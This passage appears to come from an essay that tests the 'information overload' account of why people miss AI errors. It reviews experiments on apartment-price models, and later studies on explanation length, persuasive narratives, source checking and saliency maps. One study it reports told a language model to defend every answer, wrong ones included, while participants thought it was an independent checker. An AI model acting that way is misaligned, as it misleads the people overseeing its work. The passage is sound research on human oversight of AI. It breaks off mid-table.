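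Gigerenzer and Goldstein limit the recognition heuristic, like take-the-best, to judgements from memory, but in most overload experiments people have the information in front of them. Andreas Glöckner and Arndt Bröder tested the heuristic with displayed information. Pohl reports that a model in which people combine all the cues best explained the behaviour of 77.5% of their participants, while the recognition heuristic best explained that of at most 7.5%. Gigerenzer and Goldstein consider this an unfair test of their theory, but it is close to the situation that the overload argument describes.

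### Losing a cue without being overloaded

The less-is-more effect doesn't support the overload explanation, even though people with more knowledge do worse. The eldest sister has as much time as she needs and compares only two cities at once, so nothing exceeds her capacity. Even Goldstein and Gigerenzer's computer program showed the effect.

The eldest sister has lost a cue. Her sister can tell which cities are unfamiliar, and this is better evidence of size than anything the eldest knows about them. If the eldest could remember which 50 names she had met only in her textbook, she could treat those cities as unfamiliar whenever one was paired with a city outside that group. She would then be right 70% of the time and beat her sister. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns someone who adds to her evidence without losing any.

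As in step (4) of the overload argument, new information displaces better information, but here attention plays no part. A longer test or a notepad would not restore the lost cue unless she had noted where she learned each name.

Heuristics that stop early pose another problem for the overload argument. Suppose a woman uses take-the-best, and her cues separate 90% of pairs. She is right on 75% of those and guesses on the other 10% of pairs, for an overall accuracy of 72.5%. If she adds a weaker cue at the bottom of her list, she reaches it only when she would otherwise have guessed. If it separates half of those remaining pairs and is right 60% of the time, her accuracy rises to 73%. Adding fifty useless cues below that one would not change her accuracy, though she might spend time on them before guessing.

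A person who really stops at the first good cue is protected from surplus information. Her behaviour explains why accuracy stays flat, provided the new cues are weaker than the ones she already uses. It does not explain why accuracy would fall, or why she would miss an AI system's mistakes she would otherwise have caught. Steps (2) and (4) are also in tension, because the better people are at ignoring information, the less a surplus should hurt them.

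The argument predicts harm only if we also assume that surplus cues disrupt people's search for the good ones, or draw attention away from them, even when people would do better to ignore the surplus cues.

### Cues that are hard to ignore

The best defence of this premise is that take-the-best assumes a search in order of validity, but information seldom arrives in that order. As with the shuffled file, a longer list makes the best cue harder to find. Recognition is unusual because it requires no search. A name feels familiar almost at once, before anything else about the city comes to mind. The recognition heuristic is therefore a poor model of someone facing a screen full of figures.

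Platzer and Bröder (2012), in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, found evidence that conspicuous cues interfere with judgement. Sixty-seven students memorised what ten suspects in an invented murder had been wearing, then judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. The cues were a coat, a top, trousers and a bag, and the number of witnesses who agreed about each item determined its validity. A pilot study had shown that the coat was the most noticeable item and the bag the least.

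Among students who had learned the clothes from pictures, 71% chose as take-the-best predicts when the coat was the most valid cue. Only 29% did when the bag was the most valid and the coat the least, and most of the others combined the cues. Among students who had learned the clothes from words, the figures were 56% and 47%.

Decision times support the same interpretation. Students who used take-the-best were faster than those who combined the cues in three of the four conditions, but slower in the fourth, where the least valid cues were the most eye-catching. Platzer and Bröder infer that ignoring a conspicuous cue takes effort, sometimes more than using it.

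Each group had only about 17 students. The students may also have doubted that more witnesses would agree about a bag than about a coat. However, Platzer and Bröder report finding the same result in a task about forged paintings, where this doubt would not arise.

People whose choices always follow the best cue may still take in the others. Dummel (2016), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making*, points out that people make the same choices whether they stop looking once they find the best cue or look at every cue and follow the best one. He cites an experiment by Glöckner and colleagues in which such people had all the cues in front of them. Their decision times and confidence depended on how well the cues agreed with one another, which could not have happened if they had stopped at the best one.

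These findings make the extra premise plausible, but they don't show that surplus cues lower accuracy. Platzer and Bröder's students always had four cues, and the experiment recorded how they chose, not how often they were right. A student who combines a weak cue with a strong one may judge better or worse, depending on how she weights them.

Slovic's study of handicappers comes closer to a test because it changed the number of variables they were given. They became less consistent as they got more variables, which suggests that they did not stop at the first good cue, but their average accuracy did not fall. A more direct test would give people the same extra cues either at the bottom of a list sorted by validity or mixed in with the good ones. If extra cues do harm by disturbing search, accuracy should fall more with the mixed list.

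## The apartment-price experiments in which clear models hid mistakes

Step (5) of the overload argument ends with the claim that people with too much information miss an AI system's mistakes. This claim comes from the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The five researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, posted a preprint in 2018 and published the final version in 2021. One of them, Daniel Goldstein, had proposed take-the-best with Gigerenzer two decades earlier.

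The researchers were testing whether people use a clear model, whose inputs and weights they can see, more sensibly than a black-box model, which gives only its predictions. Many computer scientists expect that people will be better at following a clear model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The researchers' registered hypothesis left open which kind of model would make mistakes easier to correct, but they later wrote that they had intuitively expected it to be the clear one.

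### One set of predictions, presented four ways

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They also had a linear regression model to help them.

One version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area, the two most predictive facts. The other used all eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only which facts went into a box labelled "model". The two-feature model's published predictions all fit this formula, in dollars:

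$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

For example, the predicted price of an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet is $840,000. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers gave the eight-feature version the same weights for bathrooms and floor area as the other version, chose ordinary apartments for which the two versions agreed, and rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000. Participants in all four groups therefore saw the same facts and predictions for these apartments, and only the presentation of the model differed. A fifth group had no model.

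In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the true price after each one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had too many bathrooms. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model valued it at $1.5 million, including $1.05 million for the bathrooms. With one bathroom, the two-feature model would have valued it at $816,000. These two apartments always came last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

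### The broken leg problem

The design draws on an old puzzle about when to overrule a model, known as the broken leg problem. Suppose a model predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg and is in a full-length cast should ignore its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 1989 discussion of the problem by Dawes, Faust and Meehl.

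They also list cases where the person using a model has information it lacks. One model of breast cancer risk uses the patient's age, the tumour's density and five yes-or-no facts about its shape, while the doctor can look at the whole mammogram. But most facts that seem to justify overruling a model don't, so people who overrule a good model whenever they notice something it left out will usually make their predictions worse.

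The two-feature model creates a broken leg problem because it doesn't use the number of bedrooms. A participant can see that apartment 12 has only one bedroom, and that few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in it. The eight-feature model does use the number of bedrooms, but it adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so a third bathroom raises its estimate as much for a one-bedroom apartment as for a large one.

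Seeing the weights ought to help here. On ordinary apartments they add little, like the neighbour who repeats the forecast, because the model's prediction already takes them into account. But on apartment 12 they show where the error comes from. The researchers saw from the weights that the model valued extra bathrooms far too highly, and they designed some of the unusual apartments to exploit this. A participant who reasoned the same way would have caught the mistake more easily with a clear model.

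### Experiments 1 and 2: worse corrections with a clear model

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The table gives their average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars.

| Measure | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | n/a |
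| Distance between own estimate and the model's prediction | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | n/a |
| Error in estimating the true price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

Participants who saw the clear two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing their model's predictions. Those who saw the clear eight-feature model were the worst, so transparency helped only when the model had few weights.

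Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. In the comparison the researchers had planned, the difference between the clear two-feature group and the black-box eight-feature group was small and not significant (p = 0.5). All four groups would have done better to copy the model. Its average error on these apartments was roughly $170,000, compared with at least $232,000 for each group.

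On apartment 12, the participants with clear models corrected the mistake less (p = 0.003). Those with the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's $1.5 million. The other three groups with models averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Participants without a model gave lower estimates on average than all four groups.

Seeing the weights seems to have made people less able to tell the model's mistakes from its sound predictions, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity, rather than more trusting in general. If it had made them readier to accept any prediction, they would have stayed closer to the model on every apartment. On ordinary apartments, though, their estimates differed from the predictions by about $160,000, slightly more than the $148,000 for people with black boxes (p = 0.02). Two unusual apartments are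 still far too few to measure sensitivity properly.

The results for apartment 11 are less clear. The groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but people with clear models ended up further from the true price (p < 0.001). Both results can be true because the first measure ignores direction. A participant who raised the model's estimate from $1.2 million to $1.4 million would score the same as one who lowered it to $1 million. In their last experiment, the researchers switched to a measure that included direction. Apartment 12 never had a true price, so calling the model's prediction a mistake relies on their judgement that nobody would pay $1.5 million for it. They are surely right, but without a true price there is no way to calculate how wrong each participant was.

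Participants may have deferred to the model because few Americans know what apartments cost in Manhattan. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the national median. The results were much the same. For apartment 12, which the model now valued at $150,000, the clear two-feature group's estimates averaged $146,000, and the other groups' averaged between $122,000 and $136,000. The difference between clear and black-box models was again significant (p < 0.001).

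The first experiment also showed a hint of the overconfidence that Slovic and others had found. On a five-point scale, people with the clear two-feature model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Experiment 3: estimating first

The third experiment was meant to measure reliance on the model in another way. In the first two, a final estimate close to the model's prediction could mean that the participant had moved towards it or that she had agreed with it all along. To separate these, the researchers asked for an estimate before and after people saw the prediction, and calculated the weight of advice:

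$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.3 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.6. A weight of 1 means adopting the prediction completely.

A thousand new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's predictions and revised their estimates. A fifth group saw the black-box predictions labelled as a human expert's, but the label made no significant difference.

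On ordinary apartments, people gave the model's prediction an average weight of 0.64 for both clear models, 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box. The planned comparison, between the two-feature clear model and the eight-feature black box, again showed no significant difference. But when the researchers combined the two clear groups and the two black-box groups, they found that people gave more weight to clear models (p = 0.001). This helped people on ordinary apartments, where the model usually predicted prices better than they did.

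People who saw the model's weights corrected its predictions for the unusual apartments about as much as people who didn't (p = 0.34 for apartment 11 and 0.85 for apartment 12), so the harm from clear models did not appear there.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested in the preprint that making an estimate before seeing the model's "overwhelming level of detail" made people more likely to notice the odd combinations of rooms. This is plausible, since a person has to look at an apartment to put a price on it. But in the third experiment, unlike the others, participants also did not guess the model's prediction, had three practice apartments instead of ten, and could see their own first estimate when they gave the final one. Any of these changes might have removed the harm.

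### Experiment 4: pointing out the bathrooms

The fourth experiment tested the information overload explanation. It repeated the first experiment's procedure but dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. All 800 participants saw the two-feature model, half as a clear model and half as a black box. Half of each group also saw a message in red above the unusual apartments, which pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

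The two unusual apartments were both invented. One was the familiar 726-square-foot apartment. The other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model valued it at $1.1 million. The table gives the average estimates in millions of dollars.

| Presentation | 726 square feet (model: 1.5) | 350 square feet (model: 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no message | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Black box, no message | 1.32 | 0.92 |
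| Clear, with message | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Black box, with message | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people with the clear model gave estimates for both apartments that were $110,000 higher than those from people with the black box (p < 0.001). With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment, and for the smaller one it fell to $50,000 and was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

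A difference can stop being significant without changing much, so a loss of significance doesn't show that the message reduced the difference. A rough calculation from the printed averages and test statistics suggests that chance would rarely produce the reduction seen for the larger apartment, but could easily produce the one seen for the smaller apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can test the reductions exactly.

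The message also lowered the estimates of people who used the black-box model, by $50,000 for the larger apartment and $80,000 for the smaller, so some of them had evidently not taken the bathrooms into account either.

### Does overload explain the results?

The researchers wrote only that the harm was "seemingly" due to overload. The overload explanation is that people who looked at the weights had less attention left for the apartment itself, so they failed to notice that it had more bathrooms than bedrooms. This is step (4) of the overload argument. The explanation fits the third experiment, where people studied the apartments before they saw any weights, and the fourth, where people learned from the message what they might have missed.

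Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The only extra information was about how the model worked, so the experiments cannot show what happens when people receive more cues about what they are judging, as Slovic's handicappers did.

Eight weights did no more harm than two, as they should have if the amount of information caused the harm. The people who stayed closest to the wrong prediction for apartment 12 were those with the clear two-feature model, which showed only two weights and a constant, very little to take in. The number of features did not significantly change the effect of transparency on that apartment in either of the first two experiments (p = 0.07 and 0.13). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that the number of features seemed to matter little for catching mistakes, so they used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment. They do not discuss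 the problem this poses for an explanation based on the quantity of information.

After seeing the results, the researchers looked for other signs of overload in the first two experiments. The people given the most information, the clear eight-feature model, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed it least closely and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The last difference is tiny, at most $16,000 on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. The first is larger and more interesting, because these people could have ignored the weights and guessed as the black-box groups did, yet they did worse than those groups. Overload might be the reason, or they may have tried to add up eight products in their heads and got the sum wrong. The researchers also mention that the negative weight for total rooms, which corrected for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms,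 could have looked like an error. All of this is evidence about how well people can guess a model's predictions, and the people who did that worst were not the ones who missed the model's mistake most completely.

The fourth experiment is weaker evidence for overload than it first appears. The message added information to the screen, so its benefit must have come from directing people's attention, much as highlighting helps people read a crowded causal diagram. It would also help people who had attention to spare but saw no reason to doubt the model. The message included a request to take the odd layout into account, so some people may have lowered their estimates because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

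In a footnote, the researchers explain that by "overload" they mean visual overload, which affects what people attend to on a display, rather than a burden on working memory. This is narrower than the usual meaning and hard to distinguish from distraction. They measured neither kind of overload. They did not track participants' eyes, ask how demanding the task was, or vary how much attention people had available, and they acknowledge that without such measures they can say little about what participants were thinking. They describe no time limit, although a flat payment of between $1 and $2.50 gave people little reason to spend long on each apartment.

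The results also fit badly with step (2), in which people already judge almost as well as possible. Participants with no model were wrong by an average of $331,000, about twice the model's error, so they had a lot of room to improve. The model's predictions helped them, but seeing how it reached those predictions did not.

### Anchoring on a guess

In the published version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer a second explanation besides overload. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model could work out that it would value apartment 12 very highly, so the guess on their screen was high. Those with black-box models seem to have assumed that the model would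 allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which may have pulled their final estimates down towards a sensible price.

Anchoring, unlike the amount of information, explains why the clear two-feature group did worst on apartment 12. That group was best at simulating the model, so it should have had the highest anchors. Anchoring also explains the results of the third experiment, in which people had only their own first estimates to anchor on.

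Anchoring on a simulated prediction cannot explain the fourth experiment. Nobody there guessed the model's prediction, yet people with the clear model still gave estimates $110,000 higher when there was no message. Such anchoring may have added to the harm in the first two experiments, but the harm can occur without it. Participants still saw the model's actual prediction, and the researchers suspect that anchoring on it led all the groups with a model to overvalue the unusual apartments. But the clear and black-box groups saw the same prediction, so this can't explain the difference between them unless people anchor more strongly on a number when they can see where it came from.

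While preparing the third experiment, the researchers ran a small study in which people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. People with the clear two-feature model made first estimates that were already closer to the model's predictions than other people's were. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments and begun to use them. To avoid this in the third experiment, they collected all the first estimates before anyone saw the model.

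It is equally possible that people missed the mistake because they understood the model well enough to apply its weights themselves, which is nearly the opposite of being overloaded by it. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will find $1.5 million a reasonable price for an apartment with three. If this explanation is right, the clear two-feature model should do the most harm, because two weights are easier to learn than eight. The harm should persist when people no longer guess the model's prediction, and it should shrink when they have settled on their own price beforehand or when a message gives them a reason to doubt the rule. The results match all of these predictions, but none of the four experiments was designed to test the idea, and it may be wrong.

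### From apartments to AI systems

The evidence for the main finding is solid but covers very few mistakes. A difference between clear and black-box models appeared in three large experiments, and the researchers had predicted its direction before the second. But apartment 12 appeared in all four experiments, and the only other unusual apartments were the real one with two bathrooms and the invented one of 350 square feet. In every case the model gave bathrooms too much weight. A clear model might hide this kind of mistake but expose others, such as a weight with an obviously wrong sign.

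The participants were laypeople who spent a short time with a simple model. An estate agent might see at once that the apartment was absurd, whatever else was on the screen. The researchers leave open whether the results hold for other users, tasks and types of model, and they do not argue against transparency in general. A court may need to know that a model ignores race, and engineers need to see a model's weights to find its faults. The researchers suggest that designers might warn people about unusual cases, ask them for their own estimate first, and hide the weights until someone asks for them.

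Later researchers have tested the claim with other systems, including language models, and some of their results point away from overload. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants could also see what the system had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, participants who saw them followed the system's advice more often than those who did not, whether or not it was correct. Seeing the conclusions made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers set the advice to be right 75% of the time in both cases, so it was no more reliable when the conclusions agreed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra detail made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect.

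## Later experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

If people miss an AI system's mistakes because they have too much to take in, they should miss more when its answers are longer. The apartment-price experiments gave little sign of this, since people were no better at catching the clear model's mistake when it had two weights than when it had eight. Researchers have since varied the length of AI answers, the reasons given for them, the evidence people can consult and what people know about a system's accuracy. Some of these additions made mistakes harder to catch, some made no clear difference, and some helped.

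### Short, medium and long answers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, most of them working professionals, to judge whether a language model's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each answer gave step-by-step reasoning and then a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning intact. They then sorted the answers into thirds by length.

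| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% | 80% |

This looks like the inverted U, and Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length answers would work best. The difference reflects how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, not just how readily they rejected answers. Sensitivity (*d'*) works out at about 1.0 for medium answers, 0.3 for long ones and −0.1 for short ones, where people rejected correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. But even the medium-length result is poor, because tossing a coin would reject half of the wrong answers.

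The evidence for the curve is weak. There were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so each length had just two or three. The researchers did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length. Their statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it can't separate difficulty from length. The model did not allow for differences between participants, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the intervals show. Even as reported, the intervals for medium and long answers overlap.

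The longest answer also had only 150 words, which most people can read in under a minute, so if people had passed their limit, it was remarkably low. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effects of time spent on it or tiredness. Length may also have no general effect on difficulty. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), a study of more than 84,000 real conversations with chatbots about money and health, found no fixed relationship between the length of responses and how often users had to repeat a request or ask for clarification.

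### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

A more informative set of experiments, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compared different kinds of help. They began with visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes is missing one panel and the solver picks it from eight options. In the first study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected the system's choice.

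| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but did not make them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy further. It did not help them catch the AI's errors, since accuracy when the AI was wrong was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

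As with Slovic's handicappers, repetition may explain some of the extra confidence, because the explanation always came last and no group made a third attempt without one.

In the second study, 100 students in five groups of 20 worked on ten puzzles each. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those given the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, whatever accompanied it. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the probability it gave to each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). They are also hard to interpret because the explanations and the probabilities came from different AI systems, and the researchers picked the puzzles separately for each group to keep the number of mistakes the same.

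The third study used four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Eighty students answered ten questions, and the AI was again wrong on four.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
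| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this experiment, students who read the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the AI's answer. Of those points, 16 came from following correct answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones.

A simple account based on quantity predicts the opposite, since these students had more to read than those who saw only an answer. The reason may be what the explanations contained. Cohen and colleagues had asked the model to explain in a sentence or two how each option related to the argument, so students could compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for the other options. For the visual puzzles, they had asked only for the logic behind the model's own choice. They also suggest that words suit a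 verbal problem better than a visual one, but they note that the studies differed in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Each group made only 80 judgements about wrong answers, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% means 38 corrections instead of 22. If the judgements were independent, the true difference would probably lie between 5 and 35 percentage points, but each student made four of them and the same few questions came up repeatedly, so they weren't fully independent. The test statistic printed for corrections is also identical to the one for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error. The lower correction rate, 27.5%, is close to the 25% that someone would achieve by ignoring the AI and picking an option at random.

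### Telling people how accurate the system is

Transparency can also mean telling people how often a system is right. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested this with about 640 people who had no medical training. Each looked for cancer in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained it. Most participants had a simulated AI aid that drew a red box around suspicious areas. It marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and half of those groups learned the figure in advance.

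People who knew the figure missed about as many cancers as those who did not (p = 0.90), but they raised more false alarms (p = 0.002). Their sensitivity was therefore lower (p = 0.02), and they were more inclined to report a cancer (p = 0.005). Both effects were small, and knowing the figure accounted for only about 1% of the variation in sensitivity.

Overload is a very unlikely explanation here, because the added information was only one sentence. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the sentence led people to trust the aid too much, but that doesn't fit the results well. False alarms rose when people learned that the aid found 33% or 67% of cancers, but not when they learned that it found 83%, which should have inspired the most trust. The researchers also consider the opposite possibility, that people stopped using an aid they knew to be poor. That fits better, since people who were told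 the two lower figures performed much like a group with no aid. The experiment did not measure trust, so neither explanation is secure.

The figure was also of little use for judging any particular box. The aid drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms in every group that had it. Even when it marked 83% of cancers, only 10 of its 58 boxes contained one. Participants were not told what share of the boxes contained a cancer, which they needed to know to decide whether to believe a box.

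Telling people how fallible a system is can help in other circumstances. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people searched more thoroughly and relied less on an aid when it was described as more fallible.

### Checking an answer against its source

Explanations did much more harm in a study in which people checked facts that an AI system had extracted from documents. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation without the article.

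The error rates below follow from each group's average accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. Each group rated its own workload on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Material | Errors caught | Correct answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 91% | 45.8 | 11.6 |
| Three passages | 81% | 84% | 33.0 | 9.7 |
| Language model's explanation | 41% | 98% | 25.4 | 9.5 |

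People with the whole article had the most to read and reported the heaviest workload, yet they caught far more errors than people with the explanation. This difference did not show up in overall accuracy, which varied only slightly and non-significantly between the groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%).

The explanations seem to have lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer more than they reduced people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The rates in the table give a *d'* of about 2.0 for the whole article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. People with the explanation missed many more errors, but they also rejected almost no correct answers. These *d'* values are rough, because averages for a whole group can hide differences between its members. A lower threshold is still a serious problem in work where missing an error does more harm than rechecking a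 correct answer.

The result also depends on an unusual feature of the design. Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants had read that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it was correct, so they thought they were getting an independent opinion when they were mostly getting a defence of the answer. Accepting it was more reasonable than the table suggests, and an honest checker might have helped them.

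In an exploratory analysis, accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with the explanation. A person can check a location against one sentence but may need to read most of the article to check a summary.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such harm when people could also see the evidence. Their 208 participants looked at eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could click to open. A third also read an explanation of the verdict, and another third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. For each claim, all participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

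| Explanation | Used the verdict when correct | Used the verdict when wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Sensitivity was about 1.0 in all three groups. As the last column shows, people with explanations looked at fewer of the documents. This is the displacement that step (4) describes, but it did no detectable harm. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so someone who read one and skipped a document may not have lost much.

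Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge AI advice. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment did not measure how much it helped. Choosing to do more research is also a mild form of error detection, since a person could do so without suspecting that the verdict was wrong. And people may open sources less often outside an experiment. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked a link to evidence on another site.

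### Persuasive explanations

An explanation can also be fluent and sensible but contain no new information for the reader. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a language model's prediction. Three quarters also read a short narrative explaining the prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The narrative appeared one word at a time to discourage skipping.

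The narratives did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they changed how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). The neutral style produced the clearest increase. Extreme persuasion produced no further increase but slowed people down. The three styles were similar in length, so word count can't explain the differences between them.

The AI was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have raised accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't rise because reliance increased at least as much on wrong predictions as on correct ones, and in some groups more. Suppose a narrative makes people 3 percentage points more likely to follow a correct prediction and 7 points more likely to follow a wrong one. If the system is right 70% of the time, the gain and the loss are both 2.1 points, so accuracy stays the same even though people have become worse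 at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues got feedback after every case, which gave them some chance to learn when the AI tended to be wrong. They had little else to help them spot its errors. For example, a narrative explanation saying that a student would probably fail because he had missed many classes used the same facts that were already in the table.

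### Highlighted images

Heatmaps and boxes add few or no words, so they offer another way to separate the amount of information from its effects. The most common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected an AI system's classification. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of these maps. Of the 47 that compared them with no explanation, 55% reported that the maps helped performance, 30% that they hurt performance and 70% that they had no effect. The percentages total more than 100% because one study could report different results for different conditions. They also don't measure the size of the effects, so they are a poor guide to what a map will usually do.

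The results are clearer when divided by task. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in the AI system, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of a photograph. They seldom helped people who had to classify the image themselves, including doctors reading scans. Maps tended to help with tasks about the AI when its prediction was wrong, but they helped with tasks about the image only when the prediction was right. In one medical study, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

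This difference is understandable, because a saliency map shows where a system found its evidence. Someone who sees that a classifier identified a wolf from the snow around it learns that the classifier is unreliable, but a doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a scan still has to decide whether the patch is diseased. Müller cites a 2023 review by Fok and Weld, who proposed that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer.

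Eye tracking shows how highlighting can keep people from noticing a mistake. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, had people inspect photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, for small faults such as air bubbles or hairs. A simulated AI system labelled each mould as faulty or not. In half of the trials with AI help, it also drew a red box around the supposed fault. In the first experiment, which had 30 participants, the boxes cut the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds.

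In some trials, the system was right that the mould was faulty, but the box marked an intact bar. People did worse in these trials than they did without a box. They spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. These trials show step (4) directly. But a single red box is about as little information as a designer can add, and it did harm by giving people a reason to stop looking. Müller and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, so not everyone stopped.

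### Quantity or usefulness for checking

Fok and Weld's proposal suggests an alternative to counting words. Information helps a person check an AI system's answer if they could use it to work out that the answer is wrong without already knowing the right one. A passage from the source article passes this test, unlike a confident restatement of the answer. The table applies this test to the main experiments.

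| Experiment | What people received | Useful for checking? | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's weights | Yes, with some thought | Worse in three experiments, no clear change in one |
| Friedman and colleagues | Longer reasoning before the conclusion | Yes | Better from short to medium, worse from medium to long |
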